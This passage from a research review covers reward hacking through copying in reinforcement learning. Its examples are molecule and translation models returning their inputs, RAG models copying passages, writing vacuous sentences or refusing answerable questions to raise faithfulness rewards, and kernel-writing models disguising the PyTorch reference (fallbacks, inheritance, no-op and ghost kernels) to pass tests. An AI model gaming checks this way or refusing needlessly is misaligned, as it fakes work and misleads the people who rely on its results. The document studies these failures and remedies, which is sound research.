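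*MolMem* also looks up similar high-scoring molecules when progress stalls, and gives a negative reward for returning one of them. Similarly, *Logos* (2026) includes example molecules in its prompts and sets one term of the reward to zero if the output matches any of them. This rule matters because *Logos* also gives partial credit for structural similarity to the target, which an example may closely resemble.

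*MFG* (2026) relies more on rewarding success. Its reward combines property improvement with similarity to the original molecule. When every requested property has improved, the result is multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2, which is larger for molecules closer to the original. An unchanged molecule improves no property, so it never receives this multiplier, and similarity raises the reward most when the requested properties have also improved.

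Evaluation scores can also favor copying. When a method finds no acceptable molecule, Wang and colleagues count the starting molecule as its answer, with a similarity of 1. They warn that a method can therefore get a high average similarity by failing often. One older system in their comparison had an average similarity of 0.88 on a task where it succeeded 10% of the time.

### What happens without a similarity reward

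A designer might drop similarity from the reward to discourage copying. Lawrence and colleagues tried this with PairIT, their small model with 68 million parameters. They first trained it on pairs of similar molecules and then used GRPO, with a random forest (a simple statistical model) predicting whether each new molecule would have the desired activity.

Their reward gives −1 for an invalid molecule and −0.5 for an exact copy of the starting one. Returning a molecule from the training data also earns −0.5. Any other output earns

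(p − p₀) + 2·[p > 0.5] + w·S

where p is the predicted probability that the new molecule is active, p₀ is the same probability for the starting molecule, and S is their Tanimoto similarity. The bracket equals 1 if p exceeds one half and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets the value of similarity.

With w = 0, the policy generated molecules that were unrelated to the starting ones but scored highly with the random forest. A second model, not used in the reward, predicted whether the outputs were active. The share that were valid, new and active fell from 87% before reinforcement learning to 0% on the blood–brain barrier task, and from 34% to 22% on the HIV task. The random forest had been trained on a small set of known molecules, and its predictions were unreliable for molecules unlike those.

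Setting w to 5 restored similarity while keeping predicted activity high. Rejecting every molecule with a similarity below 0.2 worked about as well. In the main results, PairIT with reinforcement learning reached 95% on the blood–brain barrier task and 83% on the HIV task. Enforcing similarity therefore preserved the original molecule and also kept the policy among molecules whose property predictions could be trusted.

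This limits how far a designer can reduce the similarity reward to discourage copying. A penalty for exact copies leaves the similarity reward in place, but it doesn't apply to a molecule with one trivial change. With w = 5, an inactive near-copy with a similarity of 0.9 and no change in predicted activity earns 4.5, while an active molecule with a similarity of 0.24 earns at most 4.2.

PairIT's published molecules had average similarities of about 0.24 to their starting molecules on the three main tasks, so they did not look like near-copies. But Lawrence and colleagues generated 64 candidates for each starting molecule and kept the best five, so we can't tell from these averages how often the policy made trivial edits.

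### Sentences left untranslated

Copying can also raise the reward when the output should look nothing like the input. A translation keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the words. Some automatic scorers compare only the meaning, so a model can score well by returning the source sentence untranslated.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation for languages with few reference translations. They used MetricX, a model that can score a proposed translation using only the source sentence, without a reference. Its scores range from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. When trained on this kind of score alone, models translating between certain languages ended up repeating the source sentence, which received a perfect score.

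In one example, the MetricX score depended little on the language of the output. The task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Chinese version scored −2.91, a lightly reworded English version scored almost the same at −3.08, and a Korean translation scored better at −2.36. A second scorer, xCOMET, also scored the Korean version higher than the Chinese one, at 97.90 to 89.97. MetricX receives only the two texts, so its input doesn't specify which language the user wanted.

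Liu and colleagues added two checks. The first identifies the language of the output and gives the minimum reward, −25, if it is the wrong language, so repeating the source sentence no longer earns the best score. The second matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation and lowers the reward when the translation omits or adds something.

The word-matching check brought back the copying problem on a smaller scale. A word copied from the source matches itself very well, so a translation that leaves some words untranslated gets a high matching score. Liu and colleagues warn that training on this score can produce sentences that mix two languages. Their language detector often missed such mixtures in early experiments, so they added another detector that removes passages in the wrong language before the word matching.

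The final evaluation also included the language check, because its automatic scorers could reward output in the wrong language too. A held-out evaluator does little to detect copying if it has the same weakness as the reward. With all the checks in place, the model outperformed the strongest earlier model of its size across 1,414 pairs of source and target languages.

Round-trip training could in principle also reward copying. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model translates a sentence into another language and back. The reward is the overlap in characters and words between the result and the original. If the model left the sentence untranslated in both directions, the overlap would be perfect.

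The training method offers some protection because it updates the model only on the return step. As long as the first step produces a real translation, copying that translation on the way back gives a sentence in the wrong language, which overlaps little with the original. But both steps use the same model, so a habit of copying learned in one could carry over to the other. This follows from the reward formula and was not observed in training.

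### When no change is the right answer

A penalty for unchanged outputs suits molecule editing because the user has asked for a better molecule, so returning the original is always wrong. In many rewriting tasks, however, the input may already be the correct output. A sentence submitted for grammar correction may have no errors, and a text submitted for simplification may already be simple. Penalizing every copy would encourage the policy to make needless changes.

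One alternative is to reward the gain over the original. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) trains a model to rephrase sentences so that a separate, fixed translation system handles them better. The reward is the translation quality after rephrasing minus the quality without it. Returning the sentence unchanged earns zero because the translation is the same. Helpful rewrites earn more and harmful ones earn less, so copying is the best choice only when no rewrite would help.

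A policy can still learn to copy under this reward if most of its early rewrites make the translation worse. The reward is also zero both when a sentence needed no change and when the policy failed to improve it.

Training examples where copying is right can also encourage a model to copy where it is wrong. The programmer who trained Qwen2.5-7B on grid puzzles found that the answer to some BARC puzzles was just the input row written twice, and suspected that such easy puzzles had taught the model to answer without reasoning. The model's later collapse on REARC suggested that these puzzles were not the whole explanation.

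The simplified analysis in *Wrong the Same Way* gives a rough idea of when this would matter. In it, the spread of an answer depends on the model's pass rate. Suppose 30% of the sentences in a grammar-correction set are already correct, the policy is equally likely to copy any sentence, and all prompts influence one another equally. Copying would then spread while the policy gets fewer than 30% of the sentences right, and recede once it gets more right. The 30% threshold is only a guide, because the analysis covered a fixed answer rather than copying. To see this change during training, a designer would have to count copies separately for sentences with and without errors.

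## Copying source passages to appear faithful

Search engines and assistants often answer a question by finding a few relevant passages and giving them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG answer is faithful if the passages support everything it states, but it can still be false if the passages are wrong.

Copying is harder to judge here than in molecule editing, where returning the starting molecule is always a failure. A sentence copied from a passage may be what the reader needs, or it may have little to do with the question. A reward that measures only whether the passage supports the sentence gives both the same score.

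Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained several models on such a reward. In the clearest case, a model's average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, most of them copied, while the reward rose almost to its maximum. They then compared the usual remedies with a new one that credits only sentences the model wrote itself.

### Measuring support and copying

A separate language model, the checker, reads the passages and one sentence of the answer, then estimates the probability that the passages support the sentence. A sentence counts as supported if this probability is at least one half, and the reward R is the share of the answer's sentences that are supported. R needs no reference answer, so designers can use it on open questions, but it doesn't measure whether a sentence answers the question or whether the model wrote the sentence or copied it from the passages.

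The researchers find copied text by marking every word of the answer that belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. The copy share is the fraction of words marked. A sentence counts as copied if at least half its words are marked, and as authored otherwise.

Suppose a passage reads "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1937 after four years of work." The sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in 1937" counts as copied because its first six words match the passage. "It opened in May 1937, four years after work began" has no run of five matching words, so it counts as authored even though it gives the same facts.

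Some authored sentences add nothing to the question. If someone asks when a song came out, "The song was released" is unlikely to be wrong but doesn't give the date. Pham and colleagues call an authored sentence vacuous if the checker still accepts it when given the question in place of the passages, because the sentence then needed no evidence from them. They call an authored sentence grounded if the passages support it and it isn't vacuous.

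### Why copied sentences raise the reward

Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. Let s_c be the share of its copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of its authored sentences that the checker accepts. The reward is the weighted average ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a, which rearranges to

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The support gap is s_c − s_a. When it is positive, replacing authored sentences with copied ones raises the reward, even if the remaining authored sentences are no more reliable than before.

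Before any training, the gap was large in Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the model's authored sentences (s_a = 0.847) and 4.2% of its copied ones (s_c = 0.958). If these rates stayed the same, the model would average 0.847 by copying nothing, about 0.90 by copying half its sentences and 0.958 by copying all of them. To average 0.958 without copying, it would have to cut the rejection rate of its authored sentences from 15.3% to 4.2%.

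The researchers found the same gap in all four models and on all four sets of questions. The checker rejected authored sentences between 1.8 and 8.1 times as often as copied ones. Human labels in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with unsupported statements marked, show a similar gap, with errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. The checker is therefore usually correct when it accepts copied text. But the model did not write the copied sentences, so their acceptance does not show whether it can support its own statements.

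The checker also accepts sentences more often when they resemble the source, even if the match is too loose to count as copying. Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences by their similarity to the nearest passage sentence. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third.

### Earlier findings in summarization

Researchers who study automatic summaries noticed this bias years earlier. *FEQA* (2020) notes that systems that copy sentences from an article are largely faithful because they copy, while systems that rephrase struggle to stay faithful.

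Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how copying affects faithfulness scores. They sorted training summaries into four groups by the share of their words that came from the source article, then trained the same model separately on each group, without training any of them specifically to be faithful. On news headlines, human raters gave a faithfulness score of 71.8% to the model trained on the summaries with the least overlap and 89.2% to the one trained on those with the most. Two published methods for improving faithfulness scored higher than the ordinary model, but not consistently higher than models that had only learned to copy as much.

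In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) varied how much the same model copied by penalizing long phrases that matched the source as it wrote. For a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, human raters found 94.8% of the summaries factual when it copied most and 76.7% when it copied least. A comparison of two systems' factuality therefore means little unless it also reports how much each one copies.

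Reinforcement learning that rewards summaries for being supported by their source does not always lead to copying. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained an eleven-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence news summaries, with a high reward when a second model classified the summary as following from the article. The share of summaries passing this test rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, while a measure of the length of copied phrases rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. Human raters were stricter, but the share they considered fully supported also rose, from 27.3% to 56.6%.

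The summaries became shorter, from about 22 tokens to 18. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during a similar training run and found that 27 had lost a detail. Under the same training, a much smaller model's summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries. Dropping claims raises a reward for source support, just as copying does. The training also penalized drift from a model that had already learned to write short summaries in its own words, which may have kept copying low.

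### What training on the reward did

Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with nine and four billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models, with eight and three billion. They used 3,689 training questions from ASQA and RAGTruth and sampled eight answers per question. They tested the models on separate questions from those collections and on three collections kept out of training: ClapNQ, ELI5 (requests for simple explanations) and ExpertQA (questions written by specialists). Testing four models on five test sets gave 20 settings.

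The prompt told the model to answer in its own words, use only the passages, and say so if they didn't contain the answer. The reward enforced only the part about using the passages.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA after different kinds of training. Exact match is the share of the short reference answers that appear in the model's text. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that the question alone would support.

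| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Preference training | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
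| Preference training, equal copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

GRPO without any penalty nearly doubled the copy share. The answers became much shorter within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the halfway point. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. As the reward approached 99%, the answers lost many of the facts that readers had asked for.

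Llama-3.1-8B raised the same reward to 99.8% with template answers rather than more copying. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made" and "A song was released." Exact match fell to 0.5%. Copying is therefore one of several easy ways to raise this reward, and which one emerges in training depends on the model.

#### The KL penalty

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 kept Qwen3.5-9B's copy share on ASQA at its starting level. But the model's refusals more than doubled, its answers became shorter, and more of the sentences it wrote itself were vacuous. The original model already refused some questions and wrote some vacuous sentences, so the penalty for doing more of both was probably small.

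Averaged over all five test sets, refusals rose from about 5% to 23% for the larger Qwen model and to 44% for the smaller one. The Llama models refused slightly less but copied more. The smaller Llama's copy share rose from 40% to 49%, so the penalty did not reliably limit copying either.

Pham and colleagues argue that changing the weight of the KL penalty would not remove these shortcuts. The optimal policy under a KL penalty still favors whatever earns more reward, so a heavier penalty would reduce both the shortcuts and the intended gains. They base this argument on the formula rather than on training runs with heavier penalties.

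#### The copy penalty

The copy penalty subtracts λ times the copy share from the reward. The researchers set λ to the support gap they measured on the training questions, so that a copied sentence would earn no more on average than one the model wrote itself. For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071. The copy share on ASQA fell to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group, so even a penalty of at most 0.071 could have this effect. If all eight answers in a group have full support, their rewards differ only in the penalty for copying, and a refusal copies nothing. The checker must also have accepted most of the refusals, because the average reward was 92% while almost two-thirds of the answers were refusals. A refusal would then have ranked among the best answers in many groups. This explanation follows from the reward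 formula, but the study didn't test it separately.

Many of the refusals were also unjustified. Across all tests, 47.2% of refusals from models trained with the copy penalty came on questions that the passages answered fully or in part. When the untrained models refused, the passages failed to answer the question in 85.4% of cases.

The same penalty did less harm to the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 7% of questions, up from 5%, and its copy share fell from 38% to 16%. It wrote 1.4 supported authored sentences per answer, up from 1.1. However, its answers shortened from 50 words to 40, and it answered fewer questions correctly, with exact match on ASQA falling from 35% to 28%.

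#### Preference training

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs instead of sampling new answers during training. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. When the preferred answer was the one with the higher support score, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share rose to 53.4%.

They then used only pairs in which the two answers' copy shares differed by at most 0.02 and their lengths by at most one sentence. The copy share still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%, possibly because the better-supported answer in a pair also tends to stay closer to the source in ways that the five-word test misses.

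### How one advantage covers good and bad sentences

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence in a well-supported answer becomes more likely along with the grounded sentences. Pham and colleagues calculated the advantage GRPO would give each sentence in the answers they had sampled before training. Some sentences had an advantage of zero because their answer's reward equaled the group average. The remaining sentences divided as follows.

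| Kind of sentence | Share that GRPO would make more likely |
|---|---|
| Copied | 72.0% |
| Grounded | 75.5% |
| Vacuous | 58.8% |
| Authored and unsupported | 20.7% |

Copied sentences did better on average than sentences the model wrote itself, at 72% compared with about 61% for the three authored kinds combined in proportion to their numbers. Grounded sentences, the best of the authored kinds, did slightly better than copied ones, but the sentences a model writes aren't always grounded. The update therefore favors copying over writing on average, even though it also favors grounded sentences, and this helps explain the later rise in copying.

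Shared advantages also give the model an incentive to write less. An answer with two grounded sentences and one unsupported sentence earns 2/3. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the reward to 1, even though the other two are unchanged.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores sentences instead of whole answers. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

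- less than half of its words are copied;
- the checker does not accept it from the question alone;
- the checker accepts it from the passages.

A sentence that fails any test gets zero. One that passes all three gets a credit that depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it. With the threshold at one half, the formula simplifies to

credit = 1 + log₂ p

The reward for a sentence is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.26 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at p = 0.9, and full credit at p = 1, so barely acceptable sentences get much less reward than clearly supported ones.

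The software then pools the sentences from all eight answers to a question. It calculates advantages as GRPO does, but compares sentences instead of answers, and gives each token the advantage of its sentence.

Suppose there are only two answers, each with three sentences, and every credited sentence earns 1.

| Answer | Sentence | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copied | +1 | −1 |
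| 1 | Vacuous but supported | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | Grounded | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Grounded | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | Grounded | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | Unsupported | −1 | −1 |

GRPO raises the probability of everything in the first answer and lowers the probability of everything in the second, because the first has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 2/3. ASC raises the probability of the three grounded sentences, whichever answer they came from.

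A sentence with zero credit, such as a copied one, always gets the lowest advantage in its group. That advantage is negative whenever at least one other sentence earns credit, so training never directly reinforces copying. But if every sentence in the group is copied, ASC gives no more signal than GRPO does on a group of identical copies. ASC therefore requires a model that already writes some grounded sentences, as all four models here did.

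ASC needs no reference answers or additional model, but it needs one more call to the checker for each authored sentence, to test whether the question alone supports that sentence.

### How well it worked

The main measure was the authored error rate, the share of a model's own sentences that the passages don't support. The judge was Gemma-4-31B, a Google model not used in training. The table gives averages over the five test sets before and after training with ASC.

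| Model | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 4.3% → 2.5% |

The error rate fell in all 20 settings, by a median of 38%, and the drop was statistically significant in 14. The number of supported authored sentences, counted by a second checker not used in training, rose by a median of 46%. The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 settings and rose significantly in none, even though longer answers could have contained more errors in total despite the lower error rate.

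Some other methods had lower error rates than ASC. With the copy penalty, Qwen3.5-9B made errors in 0.9% of its authored sentences, but it refused 80% of the questions across the five test sets. With the KL penalty, Qwen3.5-4B had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 5.4% for ASC, but it refused 44% of the questions. A model can make few errors by attempting very little, so comparisons of error rates must also consider how much each model still writes.

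To rank the methods, Pham and colleagues excluded a result if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals had risen by more than 3 percentage points, or if answers had fallen below 85% of their original length. This rule excluded 55 of the 60 results for the three methods they compared with ASC, and none of ASC's. ASC then had the lowest remaining error rate in 18 of the 20 settings. With a 10-point margin, the rule excluded only 29 of the other methods' results, and ASC had the lowest error rate in 8 settings, so the ranking depends heavily on the margin. A comparison without a cutoff favors ASC more clearly, because in 19 settings no other method had both a lower error rate and at least as many supported authored sentences.

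#### Different evaluators

The size of the improvement depends on which model checks the sentences. For Qwen3.5-9B on ELI5, the share of authored sentences with errors fell from 6.0% to 3.4% when checked with Gemma and from 29.1% to 21.2% with MiniCheck-Flan-T5. With AlignScore it barely changed, going from 10.4% to 10.6%, though AlignScore showed an improvement in the other 19 of the 20 settings. The direction is consistent, but the absolute error rates aren't precise.

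As a check that doesn't rely on any model, human annotators labeled one authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version for each of 250 ELI5 questions, without knowing which was which. They judged 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the ASC version's.

The answers were better supported but not noticeably better overall. When two language models judged complete answers, ASC won 51.0% and 49.1% of the time against the original model, counting a tie as half a win. Both judges preferred ASC to the versions trained with a KL penalty or a copy penalty. In a smaller human comparison of 75 pairs, annotators preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, and called the rest ties.

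#### Removing one part at a time

The researchers retrained Qwen3.5-9B with one part of ASC changed each time to see which parts mattered. Without the copy test, the average copy share over the five test sets was 33.3%, compared with 28.1% for the original model and 22.2% for full ASC. Scoring each sentence separately is not enough to prevent copying if a copied sentence still earns credit.

Removing the test for vacuous sentences raised the error rate on ExpertQA from 3.7% to 7.5% and the average share of vacuous sentences from 13.3% to 19.1%. Returning to one advantage per answer produced more supported sentences but raised the error rate on four of the five test sets. Giving full credit to any sentence above the threshold raised the error rate slightly on all five.

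A simpler method kept the sentence-level advantages but rewarded every supported sentence, copied or not. It lowered Qwen3.5-9B's average error rate to 3.1%, almost as much as ASC, but the trained model wrote only 2.2 supported authored sentences per answer, no more than the untrained model. Most of the additional writing under ASC therefore seems to come from how it chooses which sentences to reward.

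### What the copy test misses

ASC's copy test only matches five-word strings, so a policy could pass by changing every fifth word of a passage. Pham and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. Sentences with a copy share just below the threshold made up 9.2% of ASC's authored sentences, compared with 11.3% before training. Near-copies that escape the five-word match became rarer in 17 of the 20 settings.

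But ASC's authored sentences had the same median overlap with the closest passage sentence as the original model's. ASC wrote more sentences that counted as its own, but the evidence doesn't show that it rephrased each one more. Longer training might also produce evasions that didn't appear in a single pass through the training questions.

ASC also discourages some refusals that readers would want. A refusal earns no credit when the checker finds it vacuous or unsupported, so the trained models attempted most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined. Their authored error rate on these questions was 5.5%, but when Gemma compared the two responses, ASC won only 32.3% of 181 pairs. A supported sentence about a related topic is a poor substitute for saying that the passages don't contain the answer. The researchers suggest adding a separate reward for warranted refusals.

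The study has other limits. The largest model had nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. ASC had two or three training runs on each Qwen model but only one on each Llama model, and each comparison method had only one run per model. All the ASC runs included a KL penalty, so their results reflect the new credit and the penalty together.

### The case for copying more

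Copying can prevent a model from dropping a distinction that the source makes. One of the study's test questions was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. The source passage explains that the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery but does tax winnings from elsewhere. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B missed this distinction and began by stating that California does not tax lottery winnings. The versions trained with a KL penalty or a copy penalty declined to answer. The version trained to write supported sentences, whether copied or not, repeated the passage's statement and got it right. ASC's version also got it right in its own words, but it added details about payment schedules that weren't part of the question.

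Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, deliberately train models to copy more. They first compared six models' answers to 839 RAGTruth questions and found that the models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. This correlation fits their view that copying keeps a model tied to its sources, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that copied words are supported because they are copied.

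The researchers trained a model on 365 questions with accompanying passages. For each question, a language model wrote ordinary responses and several made mostly of copied text. The researchers filtered out responses that were unfaithful, irrelevant or hard to read, and a language model ranked the rest. They then used DPO to make the best copied response more likely than the alternatives. When the correct answer was known, they appended it to that response and appended wrong answers to the other copied responses.

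The main test was FaithEval, which gives a model a point for following a passage written to contradict common knowledge. Llama-3-8B trained this way scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method, which used 18,000 training examples. When the passages were accurate, the method raised average accuracy across several tests and three models from 90.3% to 95.7%.

Copying was only part of the reason. When Long and colleagues trained on ordinary answers instead of copied ones, the results were worse, so the copied text did help. But when they left out the added correct and wrong answers, accuracy often fell almost to that of the untrained model. The training therefore taught the model where to take its words from and also which answer to give, which a reward based only on support does not teach.

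Long and colleagues also distinguish useful copying from blind copying. CoCoLex, an older method that steers the model toward copied words as it writes, produced answers in which 98.9% of the words matched the passages, but they included the correct FaithEval answer only 17.9% of the time. In answers from the model that Long and colleagues trained, which was also selected for relevance during training, 84.4% of the words matched, in much shorter runs, and the correct answer appeared 37.2% of the time. Their measure counts even single matching words, so the match percentages are not comparable with the copy shares above.

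These results are compatible with those of Pham and colleagues, who also found that copied text is rarely unsupported. The two groups disagree about whether copying should count as success, which depends on the use. A lawyer checking a contract may want the exact clause, while someone asking for a simple explanation probably doesn't want quotations. Pham and colleagues accept that some applications call for quotation and suggest that a plain faithfulness reward is already enough for them. Their own results make this doubtful. Plain GRPO's short, copied answers contained far fewer of the correct facts, so a system meant to quote still needs a reward for choosing the right quotation.

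Quoting irrelevant passages can make an answer less useful even when every citation is accurate. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) compared AI search products and found that those with more accurate citations tended to give answers that people rated less useful (a correlation of −0.96). Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness ratings, and it often copied statements that didn't answer the question. The products differed in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the difference in usefulness ratings was caused by copying.

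Quotation also works poorly when no single passage answers the question. Long and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on medical questions from 75.5% to 86.9% where experts had readily agreed on the answer. Where the experts had at first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. The researchers suggest that such questions may have no passage worth copying. They also warn that their method can reproduce the sources' errors and biases word for word.

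A reward for relying on documents has the same weakness even if it never measures copying. In *CTRL-RAG*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reward an answer by how much less probable it becomes when the most important supporting document is removed from the prompt. Text taken from that document tends to score well, because the model would be unlikely to produce it without the document. They warn that summing this score over all tokens would encourage long or repetitive use of the documents, so they divide the sum by the square root of the answer's length.

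Tan and colleagues also point out that an answer can be "faithfully wrong" when it accurately repeats a mistaken document. They multiply the reliance score by a correctness score, so a wrong answer gets no reward however well it matches its source. This requires a reference answer for every training question, which a reward based only on support was meant to avoid.

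## Handing back supplied code or examples to pass an automatic check

Copying can earn rewards based on running code as well as those based on comparing texts. If the prompt already contains a working program, a model can pass every test by returning it. This can happen when researchers train models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. Other prompts contain the answers to the tests rather than a working program. Models have returned those answers when asked to find the rule behind labeled examples or to repair faulty code.

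### What the reference program earns

Most research on kernel writing uses KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks. Each task gives the model a calculation written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and asks for a custom kernel that produces the same output faster. The supplied PyTorch program, called the reference, provides the correct output and the speed to beat.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 of these tasks to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics processors. A program that failed to run or gave the wrong output scored 0. A correct one scored

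S = 0.3 + T_baseline / T_kernel

where T_baseline is the running time of the reference and T_kernel is that of the model's program. The ratio is the speedup, so a program that takes half as long as the reference has a speedup of 2.

The reference matches its own output and runs at its own speed, so returning it scores 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. A genuine kernel that runs at half the speed of PyTorch scores only 0.8. If failures score 0 and successful kernels are twice as fast as PyTorch, writing a kernel has a higher expected score than returning the reference only when more than 57% of attempts succeed. If successful kernels are 1.1 times as fast, the threshold is 93%.

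The models in the study were far below these thresholds. Baronio and colleagues gave each model eight successive tries on each of 100 new tasks and recorded its fastest correct kernel. The original model produced a correct kernel in 11% of runs, with an average speedup of 0.08 when failures counted as zero, for a score of about 0.11. The trained model succeeded in 46% of runs, with an average speedup of 0.40, for a score of about 0.54. Even the trained model would have earned more than twice as much by returning the reference, if the checks had allowed it.

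In early experiments with a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues often saw it return the reference in some form, though they give no rate. They explain that when a model can't write correct kernels, these copies are probably the only outputs with a positive reward, and GRPO then magnifies their advantage. This still happens when the group includes a correct but slow kernel. In a group of 16 with one copy, one correct kernel at half speed and 14 failures, the copy's advantage is +3.26 and the correct kernel's is +1.87, so GRPO reinforces both but reinforces the copy more strongly.

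When Baronio and colleagues also gave programs partial credit for compiling or running, the model learned a different shortcut and wrote kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. They dropped the partial credit, moved to the larger model and added checks for copied references.

### Disguised copies and the checks against them

The simplest check searches the program's text. Baronio and colleagues gave zero reward to programs that used PyTorch's ready-made neural network operations. But a program can also run the reference without copying it openly. In one example, the model put a faulty kernel inside a "try" statement, with PyTorch code as a fallback if the kernel caused an error. In another, the model defined a new class that inherited everything from the reference class. The researchers banned the words "try" and "except" to stop the fallback, and "pass" to stop the inheritance.

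Word bans take little compute to run, but they miss the same trick written with different words. Python requires something in the body of a class, and "pass" is the usual filler, but a line of descriptive text would work equally well. PyTorch also offers many operations under several names, so a ban has to cover every name. A ban on "try" also rejects legitimate programs that use it for ordinary error handling.

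The larger model used a partial version of the same shortcut. Some tasks chain several operations, such as a convolution followed by simple functions, and the model is supposed to improve performance by fusing them into one kernel. The model fused the simple functions but left the convolution, the operation most worth optimizing, in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators.

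Whether this partial copying is cheating depends on what the designer wants. A user who needs a faster program may be happy to keep PyTorch's convolution if the rest runs faster, but a researcher who wants the model to learn to write convolutions won't be. If the designer bans every supplied operation, the model has to learn the harder skill, but it can't submit programs that keep the parts that already work well.

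Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5, a much stronger model, to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for graphics processors. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, they report six disguises the model used. In most of their examples, the program includes a custom kernel for show, but PyTorch does the actual computation. The table combines their list with the earlier cases.

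| Disguise | What the program does | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | Runs the PyTorch operation | Word ban, or a search for a custom kernel |
| Fallback | Runs PyTorch when the custom kernel fails | Ban on "try" and "except" |
| Inheritance | Takes over the reference class unchanged | Ban on "pass" |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it | Search for a kernel the program refers to |
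| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Language model as judge |
| Unused output | Runs the kernel and discards its result | Language model as judge |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch compute the answer, then copies it with a custom kernel | Language model as judge |
| No-op kernel | Uses a custom kernel to add zeros or multiply by ones | Language model as judge |

Their first check, static reachability analysis, examines the program's structure without running it. It starts at the main class and follows every function and class that the code mentions, then those that they mention, until it finds nothing new. If this search reaches no custom kernel, the reward is zero. This catches direct calls and forgotten kernels, but it misses the last four disguises in the table because they all mention a kernel somewhere in the main program, for example in a branch that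 never runs.

Tehrani and colleagues therefore have another copy of GPT-5 judge every program that passes the search. The judge's instructions list the known disguises and include a label for new ones. After training, the share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, and the share on which the model beat PyTorch's own compiler rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. The paper shows that a strong model uses these disguises, but it doesn't report how often each one appeared or how many the judge missed.

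A program can return the reference's answer without containing any of the reference's code. KernelBench originally ran the reference just before the model's kernel, and the kernel's output could be placed in the same memory, which still held the correct values. A kernel that calculated only part of the output could therefore pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the model's kernel first. Searching the program's text would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the testing software.

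### Paying more for a real speedup

Instead of detecting every copy, a designer can make copying less profitable. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, replaced the speedup score with four levels:

- −1 for an incorrect program;
- 1 for a correct program without a significant speedup;
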